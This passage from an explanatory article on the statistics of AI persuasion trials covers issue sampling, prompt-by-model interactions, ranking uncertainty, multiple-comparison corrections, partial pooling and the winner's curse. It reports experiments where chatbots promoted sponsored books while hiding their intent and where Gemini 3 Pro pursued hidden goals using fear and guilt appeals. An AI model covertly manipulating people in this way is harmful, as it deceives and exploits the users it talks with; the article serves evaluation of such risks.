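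The cancellation is only partial because the gap varies, from 2 points to 12. Much of that variation may occur because a hard topic shrinks every model's effect. Claude's effect was 1.4 to 1.7 times Grok's in all four rows, so a ratio may describe its lead better than a difference in points. But the four ratios are this similar partly by luck, since the sampling error in the second row alone would allow a much wider range.

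The minimum-wage result, with its standard error of 1.4, shows only that Claude was more persuasive than Grok on that issue, among people like those in the survey. The random-effects model estimated no variation between the two directions of argument, but two estimates are too few to rule it out.

### Why more participants can't make up for too few issues

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973. Language researchers would test, say, 20 nouns and 20 verbs on many people, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics allowed for chance in the choice of people but not in the choice of words. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), who trace the argument back to Coleman in 1964, point out that there are far too many possible words and sentences to test them all, so language materials are nearly always a sample. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations,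 reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ignoring one of the two sources of chance could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Political issues are a sample in the same sense. If two models have an average gap G over all issues, and the gap varies between issues with a standard deviation of ω, the standard error of the estimated gap is:

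*standard error = √(ω² ÷ number of issues + 2σ² ÷ participants per model)*

Adding participants shrinks only the second term. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that when everyone responds to the same limited set of materials, power approaches a ceiling below 100% as participants are added. That ceiling can be low if the set is small.

The four gaps between Claude and Grok suggest that ω is around 3.5 points, once sampling error is removed. This is a rough figure, but it shows how low the ceiling can be. The table gives the highest power that a trial could reach with unlimited participants:

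| Number of issues | True average gap of 6 points | True average gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99% | 95% |

With two issues, the researchers have only two gaps from which to estimate how much gaps vary. An interval based on two values extends 12.7 standard errors either side of their mean. Counting the two directions of argument separately gives four values, as in the calculation above, but two concern immigration and two the minimum wage, so they are not four independent samples of political issues. Because the models ranked similarly on both issues, Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that a model's persuasive ability generalizes across issues. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but two issues are too few to establish it.

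Repeating the experiment with new people and the same issues wouldn't help either. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a new, and often larger, sample of materials as well as new participants. The November experiment used the same two issues as the August one. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2025 experiments by spreading most conversations over 697 issues, so one unusual issue could barely affect the average.

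The same reasoning applies to the people or messages that researchers compare an AI with. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a trial of two kinds of psychotherapy, whose results should generalize to other therapists as well as to other patients. In the August experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points and a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. The gap is highly significant (P < 0.001), and Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the new models outperform campaign ads, although the experiment compared the chatbots with only that one 43-second video.

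For the minimum wage, the study had no usable human comparison because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the result of an ad from an earlier experiment. They reweighted it to resemble the new sample, which lowered the ad's estimated effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The conclusion about ads in general therefore depends on two ads, one of which was tested on different people in an earlier experiment.

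Conversations sample a model's writing more broadly than a single essay does. If researchers show everyone the same essay from each model, they are comparing only two essays. A chatbot writes new messages for every participant, so a trial with 600 conversations per model contains 600 samples of that model's writing. All of them still depend on the instructions that the researchers gave the model, which are a small sample of the instructions they could have given.

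### A prompt that helps some models and hurts others

In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The information prompt, which told the model to argue with facts, did best, adding 2.3 points on the slider (interval 1.8 to 2.8) compared with a basic prompt. The second-best prompt added 1.4 points. Prompts for moral reframing and for deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views, did worse than the basic one.

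Chen, Kalla and Le compared the same information prompt with a plain prompt and found no overall advantage. In August, the information prompt changed the chatbots' effect by −1.4 percentage points on immigration and +0.6 on the minimum wage. In November, the changes were −2.6 and +0.3.

These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the change in each model's effect when researchers switched from the plain prompt to the information prompt. The last column converts the five-point opinion scale to a range of 0 to 100:

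| Model | Share on the chatbot's side (percentage points) | Opinion scale (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4, August | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| Grok 4, November | +3.3 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 | −9.4 | −5.9 |

On the opinion scale, the information prompt made every model more persuasive except the two from OpenAI. The average gain in the other six rows is about 2.5 points, close to the 2.3-point gain in the UK. So the trials' results conflict mainly for GPT models.

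The information prompt's effect depends on the model, which is an interaction, so the test compares the change the prompt makes in one model with the change it makes in the others. In August, the share persuaded fell by 4.4 points with the prompt for GPT-4.1 and rose by an average of 1.1 points for the other three models. This 5.5-point difference has a standard error of at most 1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The repeat in November makes chance even less likely, because GPT-5 did worse with the prompt in all four combinations of issue and direction, by 3 to 22 points.

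The individual gains for other models are much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive by 6 and 9 points in the two directions of the minimum-wage debate, but slightly less persuasive in both directions on immigration. The prompt's effect may depend on the issue as well as the model, but two issues are too few to tell.

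Chen, Kalla and Le offer two possible reasons for the conflict with earlier work. One is that they tested different models. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the result reversed for OpenAI's models. In a preplanned comparison from the 2025 experiments, the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have benefited even more.

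They also suggest that earlier researchers measured the value of facts by forbidding the chatbot to use them, which might have made it a worse conversation partner. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in their election study, so the objection may apply there. It can't explain the conflict with the UK experiments, because those researchers added the same information prompt that the 2026 study used.

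The plain prompts deserve more suspicion. In the 2026 study, the plain prompt included an instruction to keep replies concise. The information prompt left this out and added an instruction to hide the persuasive goal. Switching prompts changed at least three things at once, and models may have reacted to these changes differently. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation in November, against 562 to 769 for the others, while its conversation partners wrote the least. If long, dense replies tired people or used up the 500-second limit, removing the request for concision could have hurt GPT-5 most. This is a guess, because the published word counts aren't split by prompt. The August conversations with GPT-4.1 can't be used to check it, because a technical problem prevented the researchers from recording them.

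The possibility that GPT-5 ignored the instruction is easier to rule out. An AI rater scored every November conversation from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. GPT-5's score for citing sources and numbers rose from 1.8 with the plain prompt to 4.8 with the information prompt, so it followed the instruction but still persuaded fewer people.

The same ratings suggest another explanation. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to take action, such as contacting a representative, more than any other model did. Each extra point on the rating for these appeals was associated with a 0.38-point larger change in opinion on the five-point scale. With the information prompt, GPT-5's rating for such appeals fell by 0.6 points, which would account for nearly all of the 0.24-point drop in its effect if the appeals caused the larger changes. But nobody randomized the appeals. In one published transcript,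 the chatbot tells the person to contact representatives only after saying that the two of them agree. If chatbots call for action once they have won someone over, the appeals are a result of persuasion and don't explain the drop in GPT-5's effect.

Researchers could settle much of this in one trial that tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 with both prompts on many issues, keeping the instructions on length and openness the same.

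### How certain is a ranking?

Chen, Kalla and Le describe their ranking as stable, with Claude generally the most persuasive and Grok consistently the least. Grok's last place is fairly secure in November, when it had the smallest effect in all four comparisons. If the four models were equally persuasive, the same model would come last in all four in only about 1.6% of such experiments. In August, however, GPT-4.1 changed fewer minds than Grok on the minimum wage (11.7 points against 12.7), though it did better than Grok on the five-point scale.

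Claude came first in three of the four November rows, but some model would do at least that well by chance about 20% of the time. Claude's average lead over GPT-5 is 2.9 points, but the interval based on the differences within each row runs from about −4 to 10, which includes zero. On the five-point scale, their pooled effects are nearly identical (0.576 for Claude and 0.563 for GPT-5), and Claude ranks third on the minimum wage.

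The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. Averaged over issues, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt, at 20.4 points, and the least persuasive with the information prompt, at 11.0. It ranks second overall when both prompts are given equal weight, but someone deploying GPT-5 would choose one prompt and so would not use that average.

A simple list of ranks doesn't show uncertainty, but researchers can estimate the uncertainty of a rank as they do for an effect. One method is a simulation in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible true value for each model, given its estimate and standard error, ranks the draws and counts how often each model comes first. Another method compares every pair of models. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models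 minus the number significantly worse than it.

For the minimum-wage results, and allowing for the shared control group, the two methods give:

| Model | Effect (percentage points) | Chance of being the most persuasive | Ranks that the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 93% | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 6% | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 1% | 1 to 4 |
| Grok 4 | 10.7 | under 1% | 3 to 4 |

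The chances in the third column assume that no model was favored beforehand. Claude is very probably first on this issue, but the complete published order has only about a two-thirds chance of being right, mostly because GPT-5 and Gemini are so close. The last column is stricter because it corrects for making six comparisons at once, so a gap has to reach about 3.6 points to count. Both columns account for sampling error on one issue, with one outcome measure and the two prompts averaged. The results would be less certain if they also accounted for the choice of issues.

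A trial can also be too small to rank models. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalog. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books, and 40.7% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent.

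Each condition had about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between conditions. Each chat condition was split among five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), which left about 80 people per model. In the condition with hidden intent, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% with one model to 50.6% with another. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly in any condition.

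Salvi and colleagues infer that the ability to sell is a property of current leading models as a class. The figures for each condition average all five models equally, so the result doesn't depend on a single model, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good at selling. With 80 people per model, two models would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, even before correction for multiple comparisons. That is a substantial difference, about as large as the drop in sales of sponsored books when the chatbot's intent was concealed.

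Chance alone could produce the observed range of 22 points. If all five models were equally persuasive, the highest and lowest groups of 80 people would typically differ by about 13 points. A spread as wide as 22 points would occur about 4% of the time in one condition, and about 14% of the time in at least one of the four chat conditions. Combining the three conditions in which the chatbot tried to persuade would give about 240 people per model and reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 13 points, which is still larger than most of the gaps in the political trials.

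The trial's result on disclosure has a similar weakness. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not significant. The uncorrected confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1 point. The warning and label clearly did not stop the persuasion, but they may have weakened it noticeably.

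### When the model changes, the result expires

A ranking applies to particular versions of models, and a product's name doesn't always identify the version. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. Compared with the control group, the older version moved opinions by 8.6 points on the slider and the newer one by 11.8. In a separate estimate that compared the two versions directly, the newer one moved opinions by 3.5 points more (P < 0.001).

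Both versions were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. They predict that a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. The newer version also made more false claims, and the share rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. If a trial's report identifies the model only as "GPT-4o", it therefore omits the version, which matters more than most of the design choices the trial might be testing.

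Companies release new models faster than researchers can publish. Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment because new models had made their first outdated within months, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out too late for the second. Salvi and colleagues collected their data in January and February 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. By the time they analyzed the transcripts, they could use GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hölbling and colleagues recommend revisiting the comparison between AI and human persuaders as models advance.

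Findings about what makes a model persuasive might hold for longer than findings about which model persuades most, but they can also stop holding, as happened when the effect of the information prompt reversed for GPT models. Old results are more useful when successive trials have a model in common. Both experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le included Grok 4, and its effect when arguing for in-state tuition was almost the same each time, at 18.8 and 19.1 points. Claude's lead over Grok 4 on that issue grew from 3.6 points with Sonnet 4 to 12.3 with Sonnet 4.5. On arguments against a higher minimum wage, the lead grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points.

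Comparing each version with Grok suggests that Claude became more persuasive. The raw scores couldn't show this because the August chatbots talked with everyone, while the November ones talked only with people who disagreed. This difference in audience could still account for part of the change, as could an unannounced update to Grok. Researchers can avoid the risk of such updates by using an open model as the common reference and keeping their own copy of it.

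## How do many comparisons produce false findings?

Suppose researchers compare every pair among eight equally persuasive AI models. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), so eight models form 28. If they test each pair at the 5% level, they will on average report 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 differences that don't exist.

The chance of at least one false finding is about 51%. With 28 independent tests it would be 76%, but each model appears in seven pairs, so one unlucky group tends to produce several false findings together. Small additions to the design make the problem much worse:

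| Design | Comparisons | False findings expected if nothing differs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 28 | 1.4 |
| Each model with two prompts (16 versions) | 120 | 6 |
| Two outcomes, such as opinions and signatures | 240 | 12 |
| The same trial in three countries | 720 | 36 |

Comparisons that researchers could have made also add to the risk of a false finding, even if they reported only one. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) count 20 plausible ways to divide the attractiveness ratings and combine the survey waves in the study of attractive parents and their daughters. With 20 possible tests, the published P value of 0.015 is unremarkable.

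### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings declared significant. If a trial reports 40 significant differences and two are false, that counts as a family-wise error because one false finding is enough, even though only 5% of the findings are false.

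With the usual 5% cut-off, the false discovery rate (the share of significant results that are false) can exceed 5% even when each experiment has a single test. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from website experiments, which estimated that about 70% of the tested changes had no effect and that 18% to 25% of significant results were false. If 700 of 1,000 tests have no effect to find, 5% of them (35) will be significant anyway. If the other 300 have 50% power, they produce 150 true findings, so 35 of 185 findings (19%) are false. With 35% power, the share rises to 25%.

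Which error rate to control depends on the consequences of a mistake. A company screening hundreds of prompts for further testing can tolerate a few false leads. A regulator deciding whether a particular model is unusually manipulative has more reason to limit the chance of even one false finding.

### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose a trial produces eight P values. Without a correction, six of them are significant at the 5% level. The table compares each with the cut-offs from three common procedures:

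| Rank | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | All three |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 | All three |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
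| 6 | 0.042 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | None |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 | None |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight, and uses the result, 0.00625, as the significance threshold for every P value. Two of the eight results are significant at that threshold. The correction limits the chance of at least one false positive to 5%, however the tests are related, because eight chances of 0.625% add up to 5%.

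Holm's procedure controls the same family-wise error rate but tests the P values in order, starting with the smallest. It compares the first with 0.05 divided by eight, the second with 0.05 divided by seven, the third with 0.05 divided by six, and so on, stopping at the first P value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because if the first effect is real, only seven chances of a false finding remain. Here the third P value (0.008) is below its threshold (0.00833) but the fourth is above its own, so three findings remain significant. Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that its confidence intervals are simpler.

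The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Researchers rank the P values from smallest to largest and give each a cut-off of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. Starting with the largest, they check each P value until one is at or below its cut-off, then declare that one and all smaller ones significant. Here, with eight tests, the first to meet its cut-off is the fifth-smallest (0.030, with a cut-off of 0.03125), so five findings are significant. The fourth is included even though its P value of 0.026 is above its own cut-off of 0.025.

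Many papers report adjusted P values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula for the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Researchers rank the P values from smallest to largest, multiply each by the number of tests and divide by its rank. If a P value further down the list gives a smaller result, they use that result instead. The fourth P value becomes 0.026 × 8 ÷ 4 = 0.052, but the fifth becomes 0.048, so both get an adjusted value of 0.048.

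The 5% is an average over many repetitions of a study, so a particular list of findings can contain a larger share of errors. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a set of experiments on models without human participants, put all 166 of its tests in one Benjamini-Hochberg family, and 77 remained significant. About four of those could be false on average, and the procedure doesn't show which. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, a condition Bonferroni and Holm don't need.

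The choice of correction also affects results on real data. Gelman and colleagues tested the effect of a program for premature and low-birth-weight infants at each of eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without a correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

### What a correction costs

Stricter cut-offs make real effects harder to detect. Consider a comparison with 80% power at the usual 5% level. The table gives its power after a Bonferroni correction, and how much larger the trial would have to be to get back to 80%:

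| Tests in the family | Bonferroni cut-off | Power | Participants needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 × |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 53% | 1.6 × |
| 28 | 0.0018 | 37% | 2.0 × |
| 720 | 0.00007 | 12% | 3.0 × |

Researchers lose a lot of power if they plan for one test and then run 28 and correct for them. If they plan for the correction, the required sample size grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 28 comparisons to 720 requires only about 50% more participants per condition, although adding conditions also raises the total.

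Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that resampling methods can take advantage of this correlation. One such method shuffles the condition labels thousands of times, so that any difference is due to chance, and records the largest difference from each shuffle. Researchers then set the cut-off at the value that only 5% of these largest differences exceed. For all pairs of eight models, accounting for the correlation would lower the required gap only slightly, from 3.12 standard errors to about 3.03.

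Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict when many effects are real, because each clear finding raises the cut-off for the next. Suppose the researchers add eight easy comparisons to the list above, such as each model against a neutral chat, and all have P values below 0.001. The P value of 0.042 now has rank 14 of 16 and a cut-off of 0.04375, so it becomes significant even though the evidence about that comparison has not changed. Researchers could exploit this by adding comparisons whose effects nobody doubts, which is a good reason to fix the family of comparisons in advance.

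### Which tests belong together?

A journal issue with ten unrelated medical trials is more likely to contain a false finding than a single trial is, but nobody corrects for this. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, use this example to argue that a family should consist of tests that support the same claim. If a company tests four doses of a drug and can call it effective when any one of them works, it has four chances to make the same claim and should correct for them. If a trial compares four unrelated drugs with one control group, each comparison supports a separate claim, so Molloy and colleagues see no need for a correction.

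By this reasoning, a trial that compares eight chatbots with a control needs no correction if readers want to know separately whether each chatbot persuades, but it needs one if the researchers will announce that "AI persuades people" when any of the eight comparisons is significant. The same applies if they test ten wordings of a prompt and report that prompting works because one wording did.

Sharing a control group still creates a risk that eight separate trials would not have. If the control group happens to score low, every chatbot looks more effective than it is. Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that once one error has occurred, others are more likely, but they think this has no bearing on whether to correct for multiple comparisons.

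Trials with several treatment groups differ in whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* cites a 2014 review which found that 49% of such published trials reported a correction, rising to 67% when the groups received different doses or regimens of the same treatment. The paper also reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction even for distinct treatments. It argues for controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise.

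In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues treated each preregistered comparison as its own family and did not adjust for multiple comparisons. This did not affect the main results, because the AI's lead over each class of human persuader had a P value below 0.001 and would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for as many as 50 tests.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation trial

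The choice of family mattered more in a large trial from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investing and health supplements in Britain, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. For two of the groups, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as making people favor a riskier fund. For one group, it was told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, and for the other, it was told not to deceive or invent information. The control group read cards that also favored one side, so the trial measures the AI's advantage over one-sided text rather than its whole effect.

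There were four yes-or-no outcomes. A belief was "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or on the favored side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, and "flipped" if someone who began opposed crossed the midpoint. The researchers also recorded whether people made a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and whether they committed some of their bonus money. The P values below follow from the published counts and come from chi-squared tests, which check whether the shares in the three conditions differ by more than chance would explain:

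| Topic and outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI not told to manipulate | Cards | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | 0.0009 |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | under 0.0001 |
| Policy: commitment | 40% | 39% | 34% | 0.0016 |
| Policy: money | 15% | 15% | 12% | 0.11 |
| Investing: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | under 0.0001 |
| Investing: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | under 0.0001 |
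| Investing: commitment | 20% | 19% | 17% | 0.23 |
| Investing: money | 62% | 60% | 52% | under 0.0001 |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | 0.0046 |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | under 0.0001 |
| Health: commitment | 21% | 21% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Health: money | 11% | 10% | 10% | 0.55 |

The AI had a large advantage in investing, a smaller one in policy and little or none in health. For each topic, Akbulut and colleagues ran these four tests and four more that compared countries, for a total of eight per topic and 24 in all. They say they corrected across "all chi-squared tests performed" but count the tests by topic, so they may have corrected for either eight tests or 24.

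Only one result in the table depends on that choice. The P value of 0.0046 for strengthened beliefs about health is below the Bonferroni cut-off for eight tests (0.00625) but above the cut-off for 24 (0.0021). The result would still be significant under Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg with 24 tests, because most of the other tests produced much smaller P values.

After each significant chi-squared test, the researchers compared the conditions in pairs and adjusted the P values with Benjamini-Hochberg. Their strangest finding was in health, where the AI with no instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%, adjusted P = 0.041). The unadjusted P value, about 0.01, would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs on this outcome (threshold 0.0167), but not after one for the 12 pairs in health (threshold 0.0042). The result would also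 remain significant if Benjamini-Hochberg were applied across all 36 pairs in the trial.

The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the model's safety training made it less engaging on health, and that the cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing. But the result depends so much on the choice of correction that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on an explanation for it.

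Correcting for multiple comparisons would not fix the comparison of countries. All 12 tests were significant, and the researchers conclude that results from one region may not generalize to others. But these tests combined the conditions, so they would also be significant if people in one country signed more petitions than people in another, with or without an AI. To show that the AI's effect differs between countries, the researchers would have to test the interaction between country and condition.

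The trial also found that instructions to manipulate changed the AI's behavior more than they changed participants' beliefs. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique with those instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. The share of flipped beliefs differed by only about 3.5 percentage points, with an unadjusted interval from about −2.5 to 9.5, so the data are consistent with either a useful gain from manipulation or none. Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual techniques with each outcome, and found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. They labeled these P values as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons, so some of the correlations may well be due to chance.

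### Partial pooling as an alternative

Corrections leave each estimate where it is and demand more evidence before calling it significant. Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. It treats the effects as related quantities that vary around a common mean, and pulls each estimate towards that mean, with noisy estimates moving furthest:

*pooled estimate = common mean + (estimate − common mean) × V ÷ (V + SE²)*

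V is the variance of the true effects, and SE is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose a set of models moves opinions by 10 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, so V is 1. A model tested on few people has an estimated effect of 14 points with a standard error of 2. The fraction is V ÷ (V + SE²) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 10 + 4 × 0.2 = 10.8 points. If more participants reduced the standard error to 1 and the estimated effect stayed at 14, the fraction would be 0.5 and the pooled estimate would be 12 points.

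The reason is that an estimate far above the others is more likely to be partly luck when models rarely differ that much. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with trials of coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, at eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The eight results gave little sign of real differences between schools, so partial pooling reduced that estimate to 11 points.

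They also simulated eight such schools 1,000 times, with small real differences between them, and compared all 28 pairs. With ordinary tests, 47% of the simulations had at least one significant difference. Only 63% of all the significant differences had the right sign, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With partial pooling, 5% of the simulations had a significant difference, and 89% of those differences had the right sign.

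Partial pooling, like a correction, misses more real differences than ordinary tests do. When the researchers doubled the spread of the true effects, ordinary tests found 12% of the comparisons significant and partial pooling only 3%. But the amount of pooling adapts to the data. If models clearly differ, V is large and the estimates hardly move, whereas a Bonferroni correction uses the same cut-off however much the models differ. Gelman and colleagues regard this as the main advantage, since they doubt that two real effects are ever exactly equal and worry more about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong.

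How well pooling works depends on whether the effects are similar enough to pool. If seven models have similar effects and an eighth has a much larger one, pooling will pull the estimate for the eighth down too far. Pooling also changes only the estimates that researchers choose to pool. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a preregistered study of how people interpret scientific claims, did not correct for multiple comparisons because its statistical model pooled estimates across participants and conclusions, an approach for which it cites Gelman and colleagues. But pooling across participants does not by itself pull the differences between experimental conditions toward each other, because those differences need their own shared distribution.

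### Could any of 318 persuaders beat the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues used both approaches to check whether a few people were as persuasive as the AI, which the averages would not show. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, with two estimates for each debater, one before coaching and one after. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's effect at a one-sided 5% level, and the smallest P value was 0.010. If every persuader had matched the AI, about 16 estimates (318 × 0.05) would have passed that threshold by chance.

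By that comparison, three apparent winners are unsurprising, but 16 is too high a benchmark. The average human was several points less persuasive than the AI, so an average person would have needed more luck to appear to win. If everyone had performed at the average of their class, a rough calculation suggests that only about one would have appeared to win. None of the three comes close to surviving a correction, which is better evidence against them. The Bonferroni cut-off for 318 tests is 0.00016, far below 0.010.

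With partial pooling, the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each debater had about 18 conversations, so an individual estimate had a standard error of roughly 4 points, far more than the 0.7-point standard deviation between persuaders. By the formula above, the pooling was so strong that a debater's own results made up only about 3% of the pooled estimate, and the class average made up the rest.

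Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that a new persuader from any class would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. The calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve, which makes exceptional people very rare when the spread is small. The data are good evidence that skilled persuaders differ little from each other on average, but they can't rule out that one person in several hundred matches the AI, because 18 conversations are too few to recognize such a person.

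### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the condition with the highest estimate tends to overstate its effect, even when researchers test nothing for significance. Suppose eight models each move opinions by exactly 10 points, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the eight estimates will average about 12.1 points, which is 1.42 standard errors above the true effect.

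Adding conditions makes this much worse because each condition gets fewer participants. If the researchers divide the participants among 64 combinations of eight models and eight prompts, the standard error of each estimate rises to about 4.2 points. If all the combinations are equally persuasive, the highest of the 64 estimates will on average be about 2.3 standard errors too high. That combination would appear to move people by about 20 points, twice its real effect.

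This is known as the winner's curse. It resembles the exaggeration of significant results, but the selection is by rank. An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score is also misleading because it doesn't account for how researchers chose that condition. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed an interval that accounts for the selection and adapts to its strength. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add some randomness to the selection and use it to correct the estimate. They mention top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

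Choosing the option with the highest score can still be right even if that score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that choosing the option with the highest plain estimate consistently minimizes regret, the expected loss from failing to pick the best one. So a campaign could reasonably use the winning prompt but expect it to do worse than it did in the trial.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh data. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with their human persuaders. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and about the top 10% qualified. The researchers then measured 87 of the qualifiers using only new conversations. These qualifiers moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. Lucky tournament scores can't explain that difference, though the qualifiers' larger bonuses and extra practice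 might account for some of it.

Cross-fitting achieves something similar without a second trial. Researchers divide the data into parts, use all but one part to predict which conditions work best, and measure those conditions in the remaining part. They repeat this until each part has been left out once.

In the 2025 UK trials, Hackenburg and colleagues tested many combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization, so one could easily have looked best by chance. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the features of each condition. For each conversation, they used a version of the algorithm that had not been trained on that conversation's outcome. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and estimated their actual effect at 15.9 points.

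Chance variation in a conversation's outcome could not affect whether it was among the 500, so the estimate avoids the bias in the example with 64 combinations. But with 500 conversations, chance alone gives it a margin of error of at least 1.4 points either way. The estimate is also an average over the conversations that the algorithm predicted would be most persuasive, and the algorithm may have missed the best combination, which could have an effect larger than 15.9 points. The trial had too few conversations per combination to identify the best one reliably.

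## What does preregistration fix, and what does it leave open?

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if readers know how many comparisons the researchers could have reported. Preregistration lets readers count them, because researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can also see where the analysis later changed. Preregistration doesn't fix a small sample or a poor measure of persuasion.

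The first petition trial by Hackenburg and colleagues had six outcomes, including support for the petition, signatures and donations. To check their results, the researchers repeated their main analysis with a term for each AI model, with demographic information, with another kind of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and with one petition left out at a time.

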